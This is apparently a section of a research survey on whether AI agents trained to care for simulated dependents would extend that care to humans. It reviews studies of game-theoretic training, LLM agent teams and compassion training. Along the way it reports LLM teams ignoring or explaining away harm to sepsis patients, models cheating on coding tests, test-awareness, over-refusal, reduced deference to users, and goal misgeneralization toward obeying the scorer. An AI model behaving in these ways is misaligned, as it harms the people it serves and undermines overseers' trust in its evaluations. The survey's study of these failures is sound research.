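In the table, only weighting the other's payoff carries over from the equal to the dependent. The dependent even needs a smaller weight, because help is worth more to someone who has nothing else. Inequity aversion doesn't carry over because the dependent in this table is as well off as the caretaker when neglected and better off when helped, so helping creates an inequality. An inequity-averse caretaker would be more likely to help a poorer dependent. In the berry field, if berries are the payoff, neglect leaves the caretaker with 500 and the dependent with none, while care leaves them with 250 and 50. The caretaker then prefers care if β is above about 0.83. Because such an agent responds to the gap between itself and the other, it might help a starving dependent but not one that was merely doing less well than it could.

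So whether social-dilemma training teaches care or reciprocity depends on the remedy, and the field has good reasons to prefer reciprocity, which leaves dependents out. An agent that gives high weight to others' payoffs will help a dependent, but a cheat can exploit it. An agent that reciprocates is safe from cheats but abandons anyone who can't return its help. To help dependents without being exploited, a caretaker would need to distinguish partners that can't reciprocate from those that won't. Neither kind gives anything back in the game, so the caretaker would have to learn the difference from something other than the record of past rounds. Making that distinction would also give clever partners a reason to pretend to be helpless.

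### Language models trained on moral rewards

Language models have some moral knowledge, but they do not reliably act on it in these games. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Backmann and colleagues tested models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with stories in which the action with the highest payoff meant, for example, breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. No model consistently chose the moral action, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. The type of game and whether the model's survival was at stake strongly affected its choices.

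Several groups have therefore tried fine-tuning. Tennant and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on utilitarian ethics, which judges an action by its consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges the action itself by rules. A utilitarian reward would be the sum of the two players' payoffs. With the payoffs used here, cooperating with a cooperator would earn 6, compared with 5 for defecting, and cooperating with a defector would earn 5, compared with 2 for defecting. A deontological reward might instead penalize defecting against a partner that has just cooperated.

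Among equals, both rewards can produce a well-behaved agent, but only the utilitarian reward favours helping a dependent. It adds up the payoffs, which total 5 if the caretaker helps and 2 if it doesn't. The other reward penalises betraying a partner who cooperated, so it never applies here, because the dependent never cooperated. A designer who wanted a rule to cover dependents would have to penalise neglect rather than betrayal.

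Tennant and colleagues reported that their model applied what it had learned to other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were so similar to the training game, and the training so long, that the result is weak evidence of generalisation. The objection seems right, because a model that has learned to pick the option labelled as cooperative, or the one with the larger total, can do well across many two-player games with payoff tables.

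In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), Lu, Chen and Hansen used a simpler method that needs no reward. They calculated the best choices in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate them. One version learned the choices of a purely selfish player. The other learned the choices of what economists call *homo moralis*, a player that gives some weight to how well an action would turn out if everybody acted the same way. That reasoning could in principle lead a player to care for a dependent, but only if the player also imagines being the one in need. A player that imagines only being a caretaker would conclude that all caretakers would be better off if they all neglected their dependents.

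The most interesting evidence of wider transfer is in *Pedagogical Games*, which tests whether a model can learn to be moral by playing games. The researchers used moral rewards to fine-tune language models on purely numerical games without moral language, then placed the models in interactive environments unrelated in meaning to the games. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but a reduction that large was not typical and occurred only when the game's complexity suited the model's ability.

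The kind of game also mattered. Training on repeated public goods games carried over, but training on two-player games of reciprocity did not. In a public goods game, each player decides how many points to put into a common pot, and the game multiplies the pot and divides it equally among everyone. With four players and a multiplier of 2, a player who puts in one point gets half a point back and gives half a point to each of the others, including any who put in nothing. Selfish players keep their points, although all would double them if everyone put in everything.

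A plausible explanation for the difference is that the two kinds of game reward different habits. With a single partner, a model can do well by reciprocating the partner's moves, but that habit doesn't help when nobody has moved yet. In a group, a contribution goes to everyone equally, so a model can't reward one player and punish another, and a moral reward is more likely to teach it to contribute for the sake of the total. This explanation is speculative, but it is consistent with the payoff tables above. If it is right, designers who want agents to care for dependents should avoid the pairwise games that dominate this literature.

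Teaching agents through games can also make them do worse. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, took language-model agents through a series of increasingly complex games, which lowered their payoffs by 27.4% in a later public goods game where players could punish one another. A much simpler method helped in a different game, a four-player Stag Hunt, where letting each agent send one word before choosing raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Such messages build trust between agents that all want the same outcome, which is a different problem from a caretaker's temptation to neglect its dependent.

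*Pedagogical Games* bears on the third step. It also comes closer to the fourth than any work on small networks, because its models acted in settings far from the training games. But its training worlds had no dependents, since a player who contributes nothing in one round of a public goods game may contribute in the next.

### Partners unseen in training

An agent that plays only against copies of itself can learn conventions that fail with anyone else. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe cooperation with strangers as one of the field's main challenges. They say an agent should cooperate with like-minded partners and resist exploitation by others, so it must work out whom it can trust to keep agreements or return a favour. In one approach they describe, the agent learns a separate policy for each of several types of partner, then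 classifies a stranger from its first few actions and picks the policy that fits. Such an agent would presumably classify a dependent that gives nothing as a free rider.

Melting Pot, a set of tests that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, made unfamiliar partners a standard part of evaluating reinforcement learning agents. It separates a game's rules, called the substrate, from the other agents playing it. Developers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like. The test then mixes those agents with background players whose behaviour they have never encountered, so they need more than good teamwork with familiar partners to score well.

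The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied this method to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. Agents played characters in stories told in ordinary language, and a program called the game master determined the results of their actions. The five settings were friends choosing a pub, haggling over a price, the formation of a state, collective action by workers, and a reality show.

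Entrants developed their agents on published scenarios, and the organisers then judged them on scenarios nobody had seen. Each scenario ran in one of two modes:

- In resident mode, copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the group, with a few background characters among them. If those characters were selfish, this tested whether cooperation in the group could survive them.
- In visitor mode, the entrant's agent was in the minority among background characters. If they were cooperative, it had to notice how they did things and fit in.

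The background characters followed patterns familiar from human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. After a ranking round, the five best agents played one another to decide the winner.

The agents had moderate success at negotiating but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues conclude that the agents fell far short of reliable cooperation with strangers. The contest took place two years ago, and today's models are far more capable, so the result is better evidence about the tasks' relative difficulty than about what current agents can do. The contest also did not test training, because entrants could not alter the language model. They submitted only the code around it, which could add a memory, do calculations or reorganise what the model read before it acted.

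Neither mode tests care for a dependent. Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it takes advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. A true dependent can give nothing in return, so a scenario about caring for one would not qualify for the contest. The setting with workers involves unequal power, but the workers can withhold their labour if they act together. Melting Pot's second version comes closer with a game called Daycare, in which one player is a parent and the other a child. Daycare would test care in the sense used here if the child had no way to repay or punish the parent and the parent's reward did not depend on the child's.

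Researchers could easily adapt the method to test for care. They could add background characters that need help and can never return it, keep them out of the training scenarios, and score how they fare. Visitor mode would be especially useful, because a caretaker joining a group that ignored such a character would have to choose between fitting in and helping.

### Several caretakers and nobody in charge

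Agents may also neglect a dependent because too many of them are available to care for it. In the berry field, a caretaker loses 250 berries by making a run of deliveries. If the dependent's survival is worth 500 points to every caretaker present, a single caretaker will make the deliveries. When there are several, each would rather another did the work, since it gets the same 500 points either way. In this example, each caretaker decides at the start whether to make the deliveries, without consulting the others, and all follow the same rule.

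If each of N caretakers values the dependent's life enough to save it when no one else would, and each independently stays away with probability q, the dependent starves with probability q^N. Helping yields 500 − 250, and staying away yields an average of 500 × (1 − q^(N − 1)), so a caretaker is indifferent between them when q^(N − 1) = 1/2. With two caretakers, q is 0.5 and the dependent starves in 25% of runs. With eight, q is about 0.91 and it starves in 45%.

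In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem in teams of language models, although their agents had no incentive to leave the work to others. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

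No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, and even a perfect choice of 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many lives to give up to save money, and teams gave up more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was around 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

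Greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer who tested only single agents, or only one task, could not have predicted how a team would behave.

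To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than lone agents. The manager had split the job into eight pieces, one for each programmer, and sometimes nobody checked the whole program. When an agent on a team did notice the harm, it was more likely than a lone agent to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

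Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap in the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as the safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code, worked much better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

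The table compares the share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught with the share the ordinary team caught, across all five models. Gains are in percentage points. The right-hand column shows the gain that remains after statistically adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
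| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after adjusting for those three behaviours, as does most of the benefit of naming a safety lead. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the programmers more cautious within their own pieces. The adjustment can't prove causation, because the runs in which somebody tested the program may have differed in other ways. The evidence for the effect of naming a safety lead is firmer, because the researchers decided which teams had one. In the news task, teams also showed these behaviours less often, but the behaviours consistently accounted for the gap only with Opus 4.7.

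The remedies also worked in a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from waste management to evading sanctions. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did. All the models in the study were Anthropic's.

The sepsis patients are closer to true dependents than anyone in the prisoner's dilemma or the Concordia contest, because they cannot reward the agents or retaliate against them. In a simulated world, a single agent protected them fairly well without any special training, but the same model protected them much less well when it had eight colleagues. This bears on the third step, although here the caretaker's surroundings changed rather than the dependent. The proposals to train caretakers mostly imagine one parent and one child, as Hinton's metaphor does, and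 an agent trained that way might care for a dependent only when nobody else is there to do it. Training worlds could include runs in which several caretakers share a dependent, with the work divided so that none of them is instructed to keep it alive.

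## Language models whose good behaviour spread beyond its training

Two 2026 studies of language models come closest to testing the fourth step, in which care extends from simulated dependents to humans. In one, researchers trained a model on documents about animal welfare and then measured its compassion toward humans. In the other, OpenAI rewarded a model for good conduct in a small part of its training and measured how it behaved elsewhere. Both found that good behaviour spread beyond what was trained, but neither trained a model to care for simulated dependents.

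### Teaching compassion through documents

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They chose compassion for animals partly because developers usually give it little attention in training, which makes the effect of extra training easier to see. Midtraining comes after a model has learned to predict text in general and before it learns to answer users. During midtraining, the model learns to predict the next word of additional documents, without any reward.

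Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents from a template, which a program filled in at random from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 kinds of document and 7 styles of argument. One document was a memo to a planning commission about wildlife in cities, and another was a grant proposal for calming cats in animal hospitals. The documents presented concern for animals as something competent institutions have because it leads to better results, and supported this with made-up statistics, but they never told the reader to care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say the documents never mention humans, by which they presumably mean humans who need compassion, since their samples include named scientists and planners.

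The template also included the claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest spontaneously develop empathy for non-human beings. To test the claim's effect, Brazilek and Tidmarsh generated 5,400 documents with it and 5,400 that did not mention AI, and trained a model on each set. The model trained on the documents with the claim became noticeably more compassionate toward animals. Besides learning about animals, it may have learned that AI assistants like itself are empathetic.

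### Scoring compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured the result with their own benchmark, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), which had 26 questions at the time. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. In another, a farmer asks how to plan the spraying of cornfields without mentioning animals. A language model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it considers the animals' interests or offers a less harmful alternative. An answer that passes three of five applicable criteria scores 60%. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores poorly.

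A model's ANIMA score depends on both its attitude to animals and its ability to answer questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 10.2% before instruction-tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of questions and good answers. After training on 5,000 general examples with little about animals, it scored between 17% and 20%. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, avoided this problem by giving models two answers to each question and checking which one the model assigned a higher probability. Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, both without instruction-tuning, assigned the pro-animal answer a higher probability on 48 of 50 questions. A low ANIMA score may therefore come from a model that already favours pro-animal answers but cannot yet write a proper answer itself.

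In their main comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a version of Llama that could already answer questions. They trained one copy on about 2,500 of the documents and another on a similar number of questions about animals, paired with compassionate answers. Then they trained both copies on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals, to see whether the compassion would last.

| Unrelated examples since the animal training | ANIMA score, trained on documents | ANIMA score, trained on questions and answers |
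|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In the first row, the model trained on documents did better, but it also had much more to learn from. The documents were much longer, and a model trained on questions and answers learns only from the answers. The document-trained model therefore learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the difference in results comes from the format.

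The Gemini model that wrote the documents was also the judge, and it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. In a separate test, three models wrote documents from the same template. Training on Gemini's documents led to an ANIMA score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's broad training helped it write better documents, but the same pattern would appear if the judge scored writing like its own more highly.

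After 5,000 unrelated examples, the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. Most of the fall in the document-trained model's score came during the first 2,500 examples. After that, both scores rose, and the second model caught up. These increases are odd if ANIMA measures only compassion, since the additional training had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the two sets of questions and answers differed in structure.

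### From animals to humans

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether compassion for animals carries over to humans by comparing a model trained on 2,700 animal-welfare documents with one trained on documents about urban density. They generated both sets of documents the same way. They chose urban density because they regard it as another left-wing topic, so a general shift in the model's politics could not explain a difference between the two models.

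The animal-trained model showed more compassion toward humans than the model trained on the other documents. If the two sets of documents had the same effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The animal-trained model still showed more compassion after both models had some instruction-tuning (p = 0.009). This experiment seems to come closer to the fourth step than any other published one, because it trained a model to be concerned about one kind of being and then measured its concern for humans.

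The test was small, however. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe it as having 15 questions, but the categories in their appendix add up to 20, and only five of these are about compassion for people. The others cover power-seeking, offers to trade compassion for ability, and control questions on which they expected no difference. In one of the compassion questions, a user is tired of a homeless person asking for money outside the office every morning and wants to make it stop. The answer earns a point if it shows compassion for the homeless person. With five questions, a consistent change on one moves the average by 20 points. Repeating the questions many times makes the average more precise, but five questions are still a small sample of the ways an AI can treat people.

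Some of the answers were also hard to interpret, because the models had little training in conversation and often wrote gibberish or switched to another language. One question came from a parent whose teenage daughter had come out as transgender. The baseline model's reply contained a complaint about an earlier answer that did not exist, while the animal-trained model's reply opened with sympathy for both parent and child. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that malformed answers were equally common in both kinds of model. Even so, a judge comparing a rambling answer with one that opens politely may be rewarding fluency.

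The paper reports more than ten comparisons but does not correct its p-values for their number. A simple, strict correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With just ten, 0.007 would become 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The result on humans is therefore promising but could still be due to chance, and it comes from a single small model.

If the effect is real, the model may have generalised from animals to humans, as the caretaker proposal requires. It may also have learned from the template that AI assistants are empathetic and applied this to everyone, in which case the animals would have mattered less than the claim about AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh could separate these explanations by testing compassion toward humans in a model trained on the documents that do not mention AI. They also suggest comparing the animal documents with documents about human welfare.

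The animal-trained model deferred less to users and was more reluctant to accept deals that would change its values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think this is probably good if the model already has the right values but harmful if it does not. It is not clear that a model has become better for people if it is kinder to them but less willing to respect their decisions. The training barely changed the model's score on a separate benchmark of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction (0.365 before and 0.367 after).

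After further training on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, the animal-trained model scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the urban-density model scored 44.8%. In a forum post, Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe this 11-point lead as a result on the human questions, but the paper reports it for the animal benchmark. The lead suggests that the later training had not removed all of the compassion. In the earlier comparison, 5,000 examples erased the advantage of training on documents over training on compassionate answers, but both models still scored above 50%.

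The evidence that compassion toward humans lasts is weaker, because the second human test seems to have followed only 100 steps of instruction-tuning, while the ANIMA comparison followed 500.

### Helpfulness training can weaken compassion

Before releasing a caretaker trained in a simulated world, a developer would probably also train it to be useful, which could weaken whatever care it had learned. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this in *Helpfulness Hurts*, using a Llama model already trained on 3,000 animal-welfare documents. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general help, such as answering questions and summarising text, and another on 5,000 programming examples.

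On 30 English questions from a larger version of ANIMA, the original model scored 60.2%. The copy trained on general help scored 35.7%, and the copy trained on programming scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the original's score. Seawell and colleagues suggest that general help and compassion use overlapping parts of the network, so training on one disturbs the other, and that programming uses different parts, but they did not look inside the network to check.

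Reinforcement learning lowered the score more, with fewer examples. After 1,500 examples, the score was 15.4% when the training was on general help and 30.3% when it was on programming. Seawell and colleagues point out that the rewards came from models trained on human preferences, which give little weight to animals. But in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's earlier work, reinforcement learning from a similar source had not reduced compassion, so something else about the training must also matter.

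The comparison has no third subject, such as mathematics, so it can't show whether programming protects compassion or this particular set of general examples harms it. The set has known errors and badly written answers. After training on it, the model also scored 22%, down from 56%, on control questions that check whether it avoids attributing feelings to things that cannot have them. This drop suggests that it had become worse at answering questions in general.

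Seawell and colleagues also used Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty (MORU), a benchmark developed from the earlier human test. In one of its scenarios, someone caring for a grandmother with dementia has started to snap at her because she keeps asking the same questions. The model trained on programming suggested reassuring the grandmother and finding out whether she was asking out of fear, and scored 67%. The model trained on general help wrote about reducing agitation and gaps in patient care plans, and scored zero.

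On MORU's 67 English scenarios, the programming-trained model scored 71.9%, the original 58.0% and the model trained on general help 46.4%. When Seawell and colleagues ran the same English scenarios as part of a three-language test, the gap between the two further-trained models was 2.8 points instead of 25.5, which makes the larger gap hard to trust. The experiment also can't confirm that compassion spreads from animals to humans, because all three models had read the animal documents.

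### Rewarding good conduct in conversations

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with rewards instead of documents. They wanted to know whether good behaviour can spread the way bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly.

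They first listed 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about harm. A language model then wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one of 12 areas, such as health, education, law or engineering. Caution might mean helping someone come off a medicine safely in one conversation, and in another, installing a risky software update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer and a list of failures to avoid. The prompts required cases with competing interests or uncertain facts, so that a model could not do well simply by refusing or agreeing.

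Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained a model by reinforcement learning, taking 5% of the data from these conversations and 95% from OpenAI's standard training. Their baseline started from the same model and was trained with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the first model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

That result shows only that the model learned what it was trained to do. The more important tests were 53 evaluations that other researchers or OpenAI teams had built separately. They covered lying, cheating on programming tasks, harmful actions by agents and the quality of health advice, among other things. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were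 significant.

One explanation is that all these evaluations partly measure the same tendency. Before the training experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. If good behaviour were a single quality, a model that did well on one evaluation would usually do well on the others. The average correlation was 0.107, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. That is more than chance would produce, so the models seem to share some general tendency, but it explains only part of how they behave.

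### Training on health alone

Some of the conversations resembled the outside evaluations, so the gains might have come from practice on similar material. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model in which the special 5% contained only health conversations, and measured it on evaluations unrelated to health.

The health-trained model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline. The clearest gain came on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. On a scale where higher scores mean less cheating, the health-trained model scored 0.400 and the baseline 0.136. On a general test of misalignment, the health-trained model scored 0.877 and the baseline 0.840, an improvement that could be due to chance.

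In another run, they removed all health and science conversations from the special 5%. The model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some scored with criteria written by doctors, so practice on health questions can't explain those gains.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues say the spread from health to other areas initially surprised them. They had noticed that models trained on a lot of health data did particularly well on tests of safety and benefit. Earlier OpenAI research had also found that training on bad health advice could make a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

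The health-only run shows transfer from one subject to another, but the training and the tests still had much in common. A model rewarded for admitting that the evidence for a treatment is weak can use the same honesty when a program fails its tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this overlap as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits influence behaviour in many situations. The equivalent for a caretaker would be learning to notice one dependent's needs and then noticing those of a different dependent in a new world. That is closer to the third step than to the fourth, since the health conversations were already about human patients.

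### The same conversations with a different reward

Unlike the baseline, the trained model had seen the special conversations and had earned reward for showing good traits in them. Training on conversations about difficult moral situations might have been enough to change its behaviour, even without that reward. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions.

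On ten representative evaluations, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. Both models were trained on the same conversations, so the difference must come from what each was rewarded for.

This is the study's most useful result for anyone designing a world with dependents. It suggests that a caretaker would not learn to care just by spending time among beings that need help. Yoshida and Man's much smaller agents similarly ignored a dependent's hunger when they could see it but gained nothing from relieving it. The OpenAI result suggests the same holds for a model that had already learned a great deal about human morality.

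The control doesn't show which of the 15 traits mattered. For instance, rewarding truthfulness alone, without fairness or concern for people, might have reduced cheating on programming tasks. To test whether care spreads, researchers would need to reward it separately from the other traits.

### Refusals and real users

A model can look safer just by refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The increase was largest in a test about users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, where refusals rose from 7% to 40%. Refusing may sometimes be right in such a conversation, but it can also leave a lonely person without help.

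Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where both models gave an answer. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 measured traits the training had rewarded. Without those seven, the average gain is about 0.061.

This smaller gain was uneven. The trained model did clearly better on medical questions and on programming tasks that encouraged cheating. But its score rose only 0.002 on a test of scheming and fell 0.003 on a test of deception in its written reasoning. More frequent refusals may therefore account for much of the improvement on those last two tests.

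The training did not seem to make the model less capable. Its score on a demanding software test rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, and it also did better on graduate-level science questions. These gains make the alignment results slightly harder to interpret, because a more capable model may also give more accurate health advice. But capability is unlikely to explain all of the results, since being better at programming would not obviously make a model cheat less.

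The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these 16, but its average gain on them was only 3.6 points. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The improvement seems to extend to real users, but at less than a third of the size. The evaluations also differ in other ways, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the model was recognising tests.

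The problem remains with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's awareness of being tested as one of the limits on what the company's alignment evaluations can show about behaviour in new situations.

### Harmful prompts and harmful training

The second step is to test whether care lasts after its reward stops. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to push the model into bad behaviour, first with instructions and then with further training, rather than simply stopping the reward and continuing training.

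The instructions told the models to play a role, such as a medical adviser who gives misleading and overconfident advice. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better.

| Role in the instructions | Baseline | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Adviser who gives forbidden mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
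| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical role lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119. The careful role improved both by about the same amount, so the trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions. Developers would want a caretaker to accept reasonable directions but resist an order to neglect someone. All the roles concerned health, though, so the test doesn't show whether the model would resist harmful instructions on other subjects equally well.

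For the other test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The trained model's scores on two health evaluations fell slightly less than the comparison model's, by 0.31 and 0.21 compared with 0.35 and 0.30. The difference was much greater on three broader alignment evaluations, where the trained model's score fell by an average of about 0.10 and the comparison model's by about 0.36.

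The comparison model was a weaker baseline than the one in the other experiments, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that good traits can survive hostile training. The comparison model had skipped the reinforcement learning stage, while the trained model had gone through a large amount of it, 95% of which was ordinary training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change. To isolate the effect of the beneficial traits, they would have to give the same harmful training to the compute-matched baseline.

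The test also differs from what a caretaker would face when its reward for care stops. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice teaches a model to imitate harmful answers, whereas a caretaker would discover for itself that neglect earned more reward. A model might resist one of these pressures but not the other.

### From conversations to caretaking

The traits that OpenAI rewarded include much of what the caretaker proposal is meant to produce. One is noticing when one side has more power and protecting the weaker side's safety and agency. On new conversations that tested this trait, the trained model scored 0.724 and the baseline 0.499. Another trait is helping in ways that protect people's safety and dignity. OpenAI rewarded treating humans well from the start, so the model did not have to extend its concern to them from some other being.

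Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment does move from animals to humans, but their model read about institutions that looked after animals and never looked after one itself. Reading may teach a model what care looks like and lead it to write more considerate answers, but it gives the model no practice in noticing that a dependent is getting worse, choosing a response and finding out whether it helped.

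OpenAI's conversations involve more practice, but the reward depends on the answer, not on what happens afterwards. If the model advises a patient to see a doctor, no simulated patient recovers or gets worse. In the berry field, the dependent starves if the food arrives too late, however kind the caretaker's intentions seem. A training world like this could expose a model that had learned to sound caring without checking whether its help worked.

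A model also gives up very little by caring for the user in these conversations. A considerate answer takes no more effort than a careless one, and the model gets no separate reward for neglecting the user. The caretaker in the berry field, by contrast, gives up half its store to keep the dependent alive. It also controls whether the dependent eats, while a person talking to a chatbot can usually ignore its advice or ask someone else. Training in conversation therefore leaves out most of the situation that the role-reversal argument relies on.

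The OpenAI study nevertheless challenges the caretaker proposal. If developers want a model to treat people well, they can reward it for doing so in realistic conversations about people, and some of the good behaviour will spread. Training with simulated dependents would be unnecessary unless it taught something that this more direct training misses. Most likely, that would be how to behave when the model would gain by neglecting someone who has no power. But developers could also make the weaker characters in a simulation human, so that they would not have to rely on care transferring from one kind of being to another.

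## When training fails to spread or teaches the wrong lesson

A caretaker can feed its simulated dependents perfectly and still behave badly elsewhere. Its care may appear only in worlds much like the training world. It may have learned a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. Or it may have picked up a bad habit, such as cheating on its score, that spreads to situations its designer never considered. Researchers have produced all three failures in other kinds of training. Their results bear mainly on the third and fourth steps, help for unfamiliar dependents and help for humans.

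### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

The best-known example of learning the wrong goal comes from a platform game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which earned it 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned something like "go right", which had earned the same reward in training as "get the coin".

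Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The reward was correct, and the agent scored poorly on it once the coin moved. If the reward had been badly written, the agent would have done something unwanted and scored well.

In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key was a good plan. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest,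 although half were useless.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or brings more frequent feedback. Caretaking offers many such substitutes. Each rule in this table could keep the dependent in the berry field alive.

| What the caretaker may have learned | Why it worked in training | A change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Take berries to the den | The dependent never left the den | The dependent moves |
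| Keep this meter high | The meter always matched the dependent's energy | The meter sticks, or the dependent needs water |
| Gather berries | Deliveries require berries | Berries are plentiful and the dependent is hungry |
| Come when called | Hungry dependents always called | A dependent is too weak to call |
| Decide for the other agent | The dependent never had a better plan | A capable dependent refuses help |
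| Obey whoever scores me | The scorer always wanted the dependent fed | The scorer wants it neglected |

The last rule would be especially hard to detect. A caretaker that obeyed whoever scored it would also treat human testers well, because they would be scoring it. The rule would fail only when the scorer wanted something that harmed someone else, or when the caretaker no longer expected anyone to score it.

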